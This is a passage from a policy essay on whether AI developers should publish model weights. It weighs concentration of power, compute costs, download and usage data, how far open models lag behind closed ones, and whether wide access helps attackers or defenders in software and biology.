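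Bostrom thought openness could help with the second problem. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will stay close to the lead, and it becomes less likely that one of them can monopolize the benefits. But a close race also makes it harder to be cautious. If making a finished system safe takes six more months of work, a developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, while one with rivals just behind it may lose the lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom therefore saw a conflict between preventing monopoly and leaving time for safety work, and the 2026 dispute over pacing agreements involves the same conflict.

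Bostrom also asked who would gain if openness did spread the knowledge. Once everyone has the algorithms, the main remaining advantages are compute and data. Compute costs money, and governments can partly control it, so influence over AI would more closely follow existing wealth and power. Some people might prefer that to rule by whichever lab happened to make the crucial discovery. But if computing power were already plentiful and only one idea were missing, openness could instead let a small group add that idea to everything the others had published and win. Bostrom did not know whether compute or ideas would be the bottleneck. In 2026, with frontier training runs costing billions of dollars, compute looks much more likely.

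Bostrom distinguished between a small group capturing the future for itself and the world acquiring an institution able to solve its largest coordination problems, though people often conflate the two. Such an institution could represent a great many people, so someone can consistently fear the first outcome and want the second. This is one reason why opposing concentrated power doesn't by itself commit anyone to opposing global agreements on AI.

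Another of his observations applies to companies that promise openness. A lab might publish its work early on, when the danger is small, and stop later. If it can stop, outsiders can't rely on it to share the most powerful systems when they arrive, which was much of the reason for wanting openness. Weights are partly an exception because nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded, but the lab can still break its promise to publish the next one.

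Meta's case shows how easily a company can abandon its support for openness. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg gave the argument its modern form by applying it to downloadable models rather than papers and code. He wrote that open source would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. By July 2025, Fortune reported, he was emphasizing the risks of very advanced AI, and Meta later turned away from open releases.

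In the summer of 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, restated the worry in response to Anthropic's hidden limits. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he grants that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are coming to control, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. He objects less to Anthropic's policy as a bad decision than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system," which is close to Pettit's point about the kind master.

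Konwinski takes the early internet as his example. Telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to make it a closed system, he writes, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built it so that anyone could add to it without asking permission. He calls for a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and willing companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He rejects "openness at all costs" and does not conclude that every lab should publish its weights.

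Zuckerberg returned to the subject with a broader theory in an essay that August. He argued that no superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to favor some of them. He concluded that safety must come from a balance of power, in which people with their own AI check one another as they do in markets and democracies. He thought the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded. He also said that Meta is the company mainly building superintelligence for individuals. His theory therefore suits Meta's business, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

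### The argument in five premises

The versions differ in what they want opened, but the argument for open weights can be put in one form:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. If developers keep advanced AI closed, that power stays with a few.
3. Publishing the weights spreads the power to many more people.
4. Power spread in this way is safer, or more just, than power in a few hands.
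5. No less costly remedy is enough.

Therefore, developers should publish the weights of advanced AI models.

The argument needs all five premises. Konwinski, for example, accepts something close to the first two but doesn't draw the conclusion, because he has another remedy in mind. The third depends on how much a person can do with a downloaded model, and the fourth on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The first, second and fifth are mainly about institutions, and the events of June 2026 bear on all of them.

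"Power" in the first premise covers two things. One is the power to affect the world at large. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Whoever controls such a model could break into a great many computers. The other is power over the people who depend on a model, because its owner can withhold it, weaken it or raise its price. Even a model that isn't dangerous, such as a translation program, would give its owner this power if enough people had built their work around it. Konwinski's comparison of AI with railroads and electricity is mostly about this kind of dependence.

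The premise is true of both kinds of power today, but the amount of power depends on the owner's lead. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy most innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. If he is right, a lab's power over the world passes to its rivals fairly soon, unless a self-improving model lets the lab extend its lead. Power over users can last longer, because a business that has built its systems around one model needs time and money to switch.

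Open weights affect these two kinds of power differently. They directly address dependence, because the original developer can't remotely weaken a downloaded copy. But publishing a model that can break into computers doesn't reduce that power; it gives it to more people. A researcher who resented Fable's hidden limits therefore has a good reason to want open weights even if the fourth premise is doubtful, while the argument works for someone who fears what a lab could do to its enemies with Mythos only if that premise is true.

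The second premise concerns control of a model, and far fewer people control a model than use it. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a closed model can still be used very widely. Access to the most capable models was more limited. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, and GPT-5.6 at first went only to approved customers. In each case the company, the government or both decided who got access.

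Konwinski gives good reasons to think that the number of such deciders will stay small. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, large amounts of compute are hard to get, and the universities that produced many of the underlying ideas have little access to the best systems. But several closed labs compete hard with one another, and a customer turned away by one can often go to another. That competition weakens domination, but it wouldn't have helped much in June if the government had sent the same letter to every lab, which is easier under closed development because there are few labs to contact.

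A more serious difficulty is that closed weights may not be the main reason power stays with a few. If only a handful of organizations can afford to train a frontier model, they will still decide what the next one is like, even after publishing the current one. As Bostrom points out about compute, sharing the knowledge makes the hardware matter more. The second premise is therefore largely correct, but it doesn't follow that opening the weights removes the problem it describes.

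The few who hold power might also be accountable to everyone else. A legislature could leave three labs in charge of their models but require them to publish their restrictions, treat customers alike and defend their refusals before an independent judge. The labs would still hold the power, but it would not be concentrated in the sense that matters here. Neither of the June events came close to that standard. Anthropic wrote its limits alone, and the Commerce Department did not explain its order in the letter that imposed it. These events show that such accountability was missing in 2026, but they don't settle whether it could be created.

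### Lawyers, hackers and businesses

Zuckerberg argues for a balance of power with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If only one business had superintelligence, it would beat all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic than it is today.

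Each time, he compares a single holder with universal access, and universal access is clearly better. He doesn't consider the case where everyone has some access but a few have much more. His own plan would create this case, because it gives billions of people a free agent and auctions extra compute. He also expects law enforcement and the military to have more compute than ordinary users and, in some cases, more advanced models.

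| | One holder | Everyone equally | Everyone, but some have far more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Can win with a bad case | Cases turn more on their merits | The richer side can test many more arguments before trial |
| Cybersecurity | Can break into almost anything | Owners repair their own systems | Well-funded owners repair theirs first, and small hospitals stay exposed for longer |
| Business | Beats every competitor | Many more people start companies | Large firms can buy more research, and newcomers do best where little compute is enough |

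Whether the last column is closer to the first or the second depends on how much the extra compute helps. A simple dispute over a deposit may involve only a few good arguments. A free lawyer would find them all, and the richer side would gain almost nothing by spending more. In a patent case with thousands of documents, every additional hour of computing might help. Zuckerberg gives no evidence about which situation is more common, but the auction suggests he expects the extra compute to be worth paying for. Broad access could still greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer today, but it wouldn't necessarily produce the balance his argument needs.

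The thought experiments also leave out the supplier. If both sides in a lawsuit used AI lawyers from the same company, everyone would have access, as Zuckerberg recommends, but the company could quietly weaken the lawyer of a party it disliked, much as Anthropic planned to do with answers for some AI developers. Zuckerberg's plan offers some protection against this. He promises a private mode in which Meta can't see what users tell their agents, and agents that pursue the user's goals within legal and safety limits. The private mode would make it harder to single out one user, but Meta could still change the model for all users or withdraw it.

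For this reason, the three cases support wide access much better than open weights. A closed lab that served everyone on equal terms would satisfy all three. Arguing for open weights requires the further claim that people shouldn't depend on the lab's continued goodwill. Zuckerberg barely makes this argument about domination, and Konwinski makes it but is asking for something different.

### Other ways to check the few

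Supporters of open weights discuss the fifth premise least. A developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to stop misuse or recall the model. A remedy with a smaller downside would restrain the people who control advanced AI while leaving somebody able to do both. The four main candidates are courts, antitrust law, public compute and publicly accountable institutions.

Courts can enforce contracts, punish deception and strike down unlawful orders. A customer who paid for Fable and secretly received worse answers might have had a claim, and Anthropic could have challenged the export order. But customers can't sue over something they never notice, so courts would need a rule that forces companies to disclose when they give customers worse answers. Judges can suspend a government order within days, but they often defer to the executive branch when it cites national security. Courts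 can also only apply existing law, which in 2026 placed few specific duties on a lab that wanted to refuse a certain kind of customer.

Antitrust law could block mergers between labs and stop a dominant one from excluding competitors. It is better at preventing concentration than at dealing with concentration that results from growth. In the invented market with an index of 2,836, three firms could reach their combined 88 percent share without merging. The largest could grow from 40 to 60 percent by selling a better model, and the presumption against mergers would never apply. If a court broke up a lab, customers would have more choices, but each successor would have the same power to weaken its model's answers. More competitors would also bring back the close race that worried Bostrom.

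Public compute addresses the cost of training, which open weights don't reduce. With enough of it, universities and public institutions could build their own models and study the best existing ones without joining a private lab. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes the shortage would push its researchers toward designs and safety methods that those companies overlook. That could well happen, but the largest companies would still have the most capable models. A commons would also complement open weights by giving more people the hardware to run them.

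The fourth remedy is to make the decision-makers answerable. Examples are Anthropic's proposal for a transparent process set out in law and the standards body with an independent majority that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. Such an institution could have required Anthropic to disclose its limits to customers directly, and required the Commerce Department to give reasons and hear a reply. Of the four remedies, this comes closest to Pettit's answer, which is to give the people subject to a power some control over how others use it. It was also the least established in June 2026. Instead, Anthropic made voluntary commitments to the government, including earlier access to new models and a substantial share of its compute for government testing and research.

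Supporters of open weights have a powerful reply, which is that every remedy on the list relies on an institution someone else can control, while a model on one's own computer doesn't depend on those institutions working well. Governments appoint judges and prosecutors. Whoever pays for public compute can stop paying, or decide which researchers get it. A regulator can come to serve the industry or the president. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* gives a recent example. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, used to have considerable independence, but a Supreme Court decision left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

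The reply is right that any institution can be captured, but so can much of what open weights rely on. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a hosting company, and a government can order a hosting company to stop as easily as it ordered Anthropic. Governments also control exports of chips and could make it a crime to share certain weights. The developer may also decide not to release another model. Zuckerberg wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the final ones, so the state would have a head start over the citizens who are supposed to check it.

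Someone who can control any one of these bodies can't necessarily control them all at once. The Global Legal Post expects state enforcers and private litigants to keep playing a role in American merger control, and neither group takes orders from the White House. Other countries have their own courts and competition authorities. Anyone who trusts a balance of power among AI users, as Zuckerberg does, ought to see some value in one among institutions. Institutions can also recover, since voters can replace a government that has captured a regulator.

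The reply is strongest when several of these bodies fail together, for instance because the government and the leading labs want the same thing. People would then need a model to use while they tried to fix the problem, and an open model already on their machines may be the only one they have. It has to be good enough to fall back on, but it doesn't have to be the best. Kimi K2.7, for example, was weaker than Fable, but by Anthropic's account it could do everything that had alarmed the government about the bypass.

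That makes the fifth premise too strong as a reason to publish the weights of every advanced model. It is much more convincing as a reason to keep some capable open models available as a safeguard against institutions that don't work. How much risk to accept for that safeguard depends on the model. Releasing a model that translates official documents carries almost no risk. Releasing one with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 could be very risky, and governments should first try remedies that allow someone to withdraw the model later.

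## Whether releasing weights spreads power

An open model can be a fallback only for people who can run it. The argument's third premise, that publishing the weights spreads power to many more people, therefore depends on what else those people have. They need chips, engineering skill and sometimes data. A business also needs a way to reach customers, and anyone who wants to stay near the frontier needs somebody to publish the next model.

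### Running 2.8 trillion weights

Moonshot AI gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights and stores them in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each one. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of them in memory:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The format adds a shared eight-bit scaling factor to each block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Developers also tend to store a few sensitive parts of a model more precisely, which probably accounts for the rest.

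| Machine | Memory | Machines needed to hold 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 gigabytes | 88 |
| Top-end laptop | 128 gigabytes | 11 |
| Server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, an older type | 640 gigabytes | 3 |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, a recent type | About 2,300 gigabytes | 1 |

A single recent server can hold K3 with room left for the text its users are working on. Serving many people at once takes far more memory, which helps explain why Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

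K3's design makes memory a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The model processes text in tokens, which are pieces usually shorter than a word, and uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. It activates 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts, and the next token may need different ones, so the computer has to keep all of them available. A laptop owner could store the file on a large drive and read in up to 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. At seven gigabytes a second, reading that much would take more than seven seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens could take about two hours.

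A server with eight B300 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. A bank, a university or a hosting company can buy one, and a smaller organization can rent one by the hour. Nearly everyone else has to use K3 through a host or choose a smaller model. In September 2026, Mozilla compared models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips reach the current frontier's performance within a year, though the frontier advances in the meantime.

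### Data, skill, customers and the next model

Developers share much less of the training data needed to rebuild a model than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2022 were of models whose developers made the training data available, and that the share had fallen to about 39% by 2025. Closed labs can also observe how people use their services and where the models fail. A download doesn't include that data, and a company that runs its own copy of K3 can learn only from its own users.

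Skill is a problem even for companies that can afford the chips. In a 2026 Mozilla survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put them into a working product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Respondents named security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of hosting and deployment (23%) as challenges more often than poor performance (17%). Large companies put closed models into production more often than small ones did, but size made little difference for open models, so Mozilla blames missing tools and support rather than budgets. Developers may also choose open models more often for experiments they never meant to launch, which would explain part of the gap between open and closed models.

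A company that runs an open model well still has to find customers. The large labs already have popular apps and sales teams. Alderson acknowledges in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that they also offer service guarantees and binding confidentiality commitments that a cheap host may not match. Mozilla argues that the software around a model, which determines what it can see, remember and do, can affect results more than the choice of model. Downloading K3's weights provides none of these things.

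How openly developers release their next models may matter most. Alderson warns that developers are becoming less generous. Alibaba has released some models first, or only, through its paid service, and Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.6 requires very large companies to display the model's name. But Meta has since returned to open releases, and DeepSeek has made its licenses more permissive.

If a developer stops releasing weights, people who have its last open model fall behind at a rate that one can roughly estimate. The research group METR measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 50% reliability. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data suggests that this length doubles every five and a half months for closed models. If that continued, the best closed models would handle tasks about four and a half times as long after a year, while the downloaded model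 stayed the same. That might hardly matter for translating routine documents, but a software company whose rivals use the newest models would soon be at a disadvantage.

### Who makes the models people download

Hugging Face's records show who benefits when developers publish weights. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there, analyzed weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. After excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads, they had 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted each user at most once a day. Automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so for most trends they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

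Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. The total share for companies fell from 69% to 37%, while the share for individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Much of the change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of people trained and published small add-ons for particular artistic styles. This is strong evidence for the third premise, because one published model let many people without a large lab's resources make something that others wanted.

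Longpre and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration, for models, developers and countries. They found that concentration fell for years but began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads. China's share reached 17.1%, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. That ranking leaves out more than half of the downloads, which were of models from individuals or online groups that the researchers did not assign to a country.

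The typical download is also much smaller than the models in the news. Between 2023 and 2025, the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights to about 20 billion, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful machines raised the average, while half of all downloads were of models small enough for a phone. Groups that compress and repackage models for ordinary computers help narrow this divide, though they still need others to train the original models. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

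Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a host that downloads K3 once may serve thousands of customers, while a student may download a model and never open it. The records also leave out closed models, so they can show how influence shifted among publishers of open models, but not whether the closed labs lost any.

### Tokens, revenue and customers

Routing services carry traffic to both kinds of model, so they allow a direct comparison. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue. The two figures fit together, because a closed model's tokens cost six times as much on average:

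(0.8 × 6) ÷ (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 96%

Closed models led on benchmarks by only about 10%, and open ones usually caught up within three to six months. Many customers paid for a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving all such customers to the better open model would have saved about $25 billion across the market in 2025. They suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models might explain the choice, but they can't separate these reasons with their data.

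The data come from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle says there that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. Closed models may therefore have had an even larger share of paid traffic elsewhere. But OpenRouter's data don't include models that people run on their own machines, and the study excluded fine-tuned models and subscription chatbots.

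A year later, traffic had shifted toward open models, which accounted for 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens there in August were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. At Vercel, which runs a similar service for software developers, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to the company's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached a record 62% on August 22.

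Spending changed much less. In June, Vercel's customers spent under 4% of their money on open models, so an open token cost them at most about a tenth as much as a closed one. By July the share had risen to 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, mostly because customers began paying for newer models from Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that only 6.1% of Ramp customers that spent money on AI in July paid for platforms that offer open models, up from 4.5% in January.

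These figures differ so much because they count different things. A coding agent may read the same files repeatedly and use millions of tokens on one task, while a person asking a chatbot for a recipe uses a few hundred. One busy agent can use more tokens than thousands of people. Business Standard (2026) reports that open models handle a disproportionate share of the heavy work, while closed models dominate everyday chat. Ramp counts a small firm the same as a large one, but doesn't count a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers.

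The two measures also address different parts of the third premise. The token counts show that open models can do a large share of commercial work, so customers have a real alternative. Revenue shows who has the money to train the next model, and most revenue still goes to closed labs. Neither measures how many people could keep working if their usual provider cut them off, which matters most for dependence.

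### How far open models trail

The value of that alternative also depends on how much worse the open model is. Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that open models trailed by four months on average from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates. To test for significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would increase the average lag to six months.

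The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a narrower ability, hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, with private ones.

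| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Broad set of tasks, one model | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
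| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement. A developer can tune a model to do well on public questions, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. The choice of model and subject also matters. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December in overall ability but one from February in hacking.

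Kimi K3 shows how uneven an open model's abilities can be. Developers ranked it first for building the parts of websites that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best models succeeded 20 times on average. In professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 61 Elo points in Moonshot's own figures and by 92 in Mozilla's. With leads of that size, judges would be expected to prefer Fable's work only about 59 to 63% of the time.

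All these estimates leave out models that closed labs have built but not released, which Epoch AI gives as a reason its own figure may be too low. A lag of several months may be a minor inconvenience to someone who needs a reliable coding assistant. But a government worried about what a lab can do in secret needs to know about the unreleased models, and published weights provide no access to them.

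### When openness helps the publisher most

Some critics argue that publishing models can strengthen the largest companies. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend AI systems. But outsiders still depend on a few companies for compute, data and software tools, and those companies can profit from what they give away. Meta, for instance, created PyTorch, free software that many AI developers use to build models. Because Meta uses the same tools as these developers, it can easily bring their improvements into its own products. Cloud companies also earn money when customers rent chips to run a free model.

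The download records count partly against this argument. The combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI collapsed while open releases multiplied, so giving models away did not keep them dominant among open developers. Alibaba fits the critics' account better. A November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud service. Other companies can host the same models, but each variant makes Qwen more familiar to developers who may later become Alibaba's customers.

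Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of when a developer benefits from openness. In the first of two periods, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much material to publish that would help others adapt its AI model. Another company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for a product such as a customer-service assistant. In the second period, a rival developer offers a competing AI model, and the deployer either stays with the established developer or switches.

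While running the product, the deployer's staff learn how the developer's AI model fails and how to get good answers from it. That experience, which Xu and colleagues call a data flywheel, makes it easier to keep using that model. Published tools and instructions also make the model easier to adapt, but the deployer can reuse some of them with a rival's model, so greater openness makes switching easier too. The developer has to weigh these effects against each other.

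If the deployer gains little from experience with the AI model, keeping the deployer as a customer would cost the developer too much. The developer then publishes everything to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the developer tries to keep the deployer by publishing less, but leaves the fee high. When experience matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee so that the deployer will use the model heavily and become reluctant to switch. The developer can then publish more, though still not everything. As experience becomes more valuable, the developer's best level of openness therefore falls and then rises.

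This complicates the idea that an open developer has given up power over its customers. A developer may publish a lot because it expects its customers to leave, or because they have learned too much about its model to switch. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that had charged a deployer little to keep it as a customer would lose hope of keeping it and raise its fee at once. The deployer might then adapt the AI model less, even though it had better tools. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss exceeds what people gain later from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer can apply its experience to another AI model.

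The theoretical model shows what could happen under its assumptions, but not how common that outcome is. In it, a developer can publish everything and still charge a high fee. This resembles Kimi K3's license, which has special terms for large hosts, but not a license that lets any host sell access to an AI model without paying its developer. Under that kind of license, hosts would compete with one another, and the price would fall toward the cost of the chips, as Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter.

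### The owners of compute

In an August 2026 post, Dario Amodei wrote that AI by its structure tends to concentrate power, mainly because of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more compute to train them. He accepts that open weights help somewhat, but thinks they shift the concentration toward "those with the most compute and chips," who he believes are roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware companies.

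Suppose a lab with 10,000 eight-chip servers and a university with one both download K3. They have the same model, but the lab can do 10,000 times as much computation with it. The lab can try many approaches to a research problem at once, or search far more software for flaws. It can also use its servers to train a successor, which the university can't do with one server.

Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he sells closed models, and he gives no figures for who owns the world's compute. Still, K3's hardware requirements support his argument, as does the large difference between the average and median sizes of downloaded models. The argument also applies to closed models, since a closed lab needs the same chips. Releasing the weights ends a lab's exclusive possession of the model but leaves the existing advantage of owning compute in place.

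Customers depend less on a company that rents them compute, if it has several competitors, than on one that rents them a model no one else can supply. Customers running an open-weight model can take their adapted version with them when they switch hosts.

The third premise is therefore much more convincing about dependence than about power over the world at large. Downloading a model's weights does little to help an organization match a leading lab in research or cyberattacks, because the lab has more compute and usually a better model. The critics are right about power of this kind, but that doesn't mean people without a large data center gain nothing.

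### Benefits for people who never train a model

One benefit of open weights is lower prices, even for people who keep using closed models. Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which limit what a company can charge for its branded drug. He argues that if the closed labs raised their prices fivefold, many customers would switch to open models for less demanding work. Open models can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking test would cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

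Nagle and Yue's results weaken this argument, because a threat to leave means little if customers stay even when another model is both cheaper and better. Open-model traffic has grown since then, which suggests that more customers are willing to switch, at least among those who use routing services, where switching is easiest. The best open models are also no longer always cheap. Mozilla put the price of the leading one at 60% of the top closed model's. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level. But other companies can host DeepSeek's published models and charge less, which nobody can do when a closed lab raises its prices.

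An open model also gives a closed lab's customers more bargaining power before they leave. A company can test the open model on its own documents, find out what switching would cost, and use the result when it negotiates with the lab. Xu and colleagues' model suggests that the company should test early and keep its test questions and data in a form that works with other models, because otherwise the experience it gains with one provider will make leaving harder every month.

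Open weights let researchers study questions they can't answer through a chat window. To find out how a model represents an idea internally, for example, they need to read its weights and observe its calculations. AISI says that some safety research requires this kind of access, including work by its own Model Transparency team. A closed lab can grant similar access, but it chooses who gets it and may prefer researchers it expects to be friendly. With open weights, critics can do the research too, although findings about an open model may not hold for a more capable closed one.

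An open model can protect a company from being cut off even if the company has no research skill and cannot train a model. After the June export order, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A company with a tested open model could have kept its service running in the meantime, perhaps with slower or weaker answers. A company that only had a license to download one would first have had to find servers, rewrite its instructions for the new model and check the results. For some, that work could easily have taken longer than the 19 days Fable was unavailable.

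## Whether spreading power makes AI safer

Open weights protect a company from losing its model overnight, but they may not make the rest of the world any safer. The fourth premise of the argument for open weights is that power spread by publishing them is safer, or more just, than power in a few hands. The claim about justice rests mainly on domination, so it holds even if open weights bring new dangers, but the claim about safety needs its own evidence. Supporters claim that rivals with similar AI will check one another, that defenders will gain more from it than attackers, and that many people examining a system will find flaws its maker missed. They often treat these as a single claim, but any one of them can be false while the others are true.

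### Rivals who check one another

Zuckerberg relies mostly on rivalry, both among people with their own AI and among frontier labs with different values. Rivalry can work when the rivals are roughly equal in strength, can see what the others are doing, have time to respond, and have something to lose. Two companies in a patent dispute meet all these conditions. A person who secretly spreads a disease meets almost none of them, because nobody can threaten an attacker they can't identify, and some attackers don't care what happens to them afterward.

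Zuckerberg accepts that equality is not enough against criminals, so he wants the police and the military to stay stronger than them. But to protect against tyranny, he wants a balance of power that favors individuals. A society can have both, but only if citizens control the police through courts and elections. Open weights give citizens useful tools for that, but they can't replace courts and elections.

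### Attack and defense in software and biology

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on what they are defending. In software, attackers have one lasting advantage. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

Defenders have a larger advantage because a software fix is only information. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw in a popular program, everyone who uses it can copy the fix with almost no effort. Defenders can also search their own code before they publish it, and they have system records that outsiders lack. If AI can find nearly every flaw of a certain kind, attackers will eventually run out of them. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

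But somebody still has to install the fix. A phone maker can update millions of phones in a few days. A hospital with an old scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer and then take the scanner out of use for a day, and some machines were made by companies that no longer exist. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which increases the danger to anyone who installs it late. Defenders therefore benefit more than attackers if they get capable AI early and install fixes faster than attackers can exploit the flaws.

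The lead of closed models gives them some of that time. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months in hacking ability as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. But even if the lag stays the same, the danger at the end of it grows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the increase over a year is:

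2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

If open models followed the same path a few months behind, then after a year an attacker with a downloaded model could complete tasks almost six times as long. Defenders would face much stronger attacks with no more time to prepare than before. The estimate may be too low, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, restricting open weights would only delay the spread of those abilities. The delay would still help some defenders, such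 as a hospital that needs another six months to replace a vulnerable scanner.

Biology is different because a vaccine can't spread over the internet like a software update. Researchers have to identify the disease, design a vaccine and test it on volunteers. Then factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers must deliver them to people who may not want them. Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, was very fast but still took about seven months to get its first vaccine authorized, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer.

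Dario Amodei used this example in his reply to the open-weights letter, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, according to Willison. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. He worries that capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry rather than a finding, and wants both open and closed models rigorously tested before release to settle the question.

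Zuckerberg is less confident about biology than about software. He recommends "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that for decades people have been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy."

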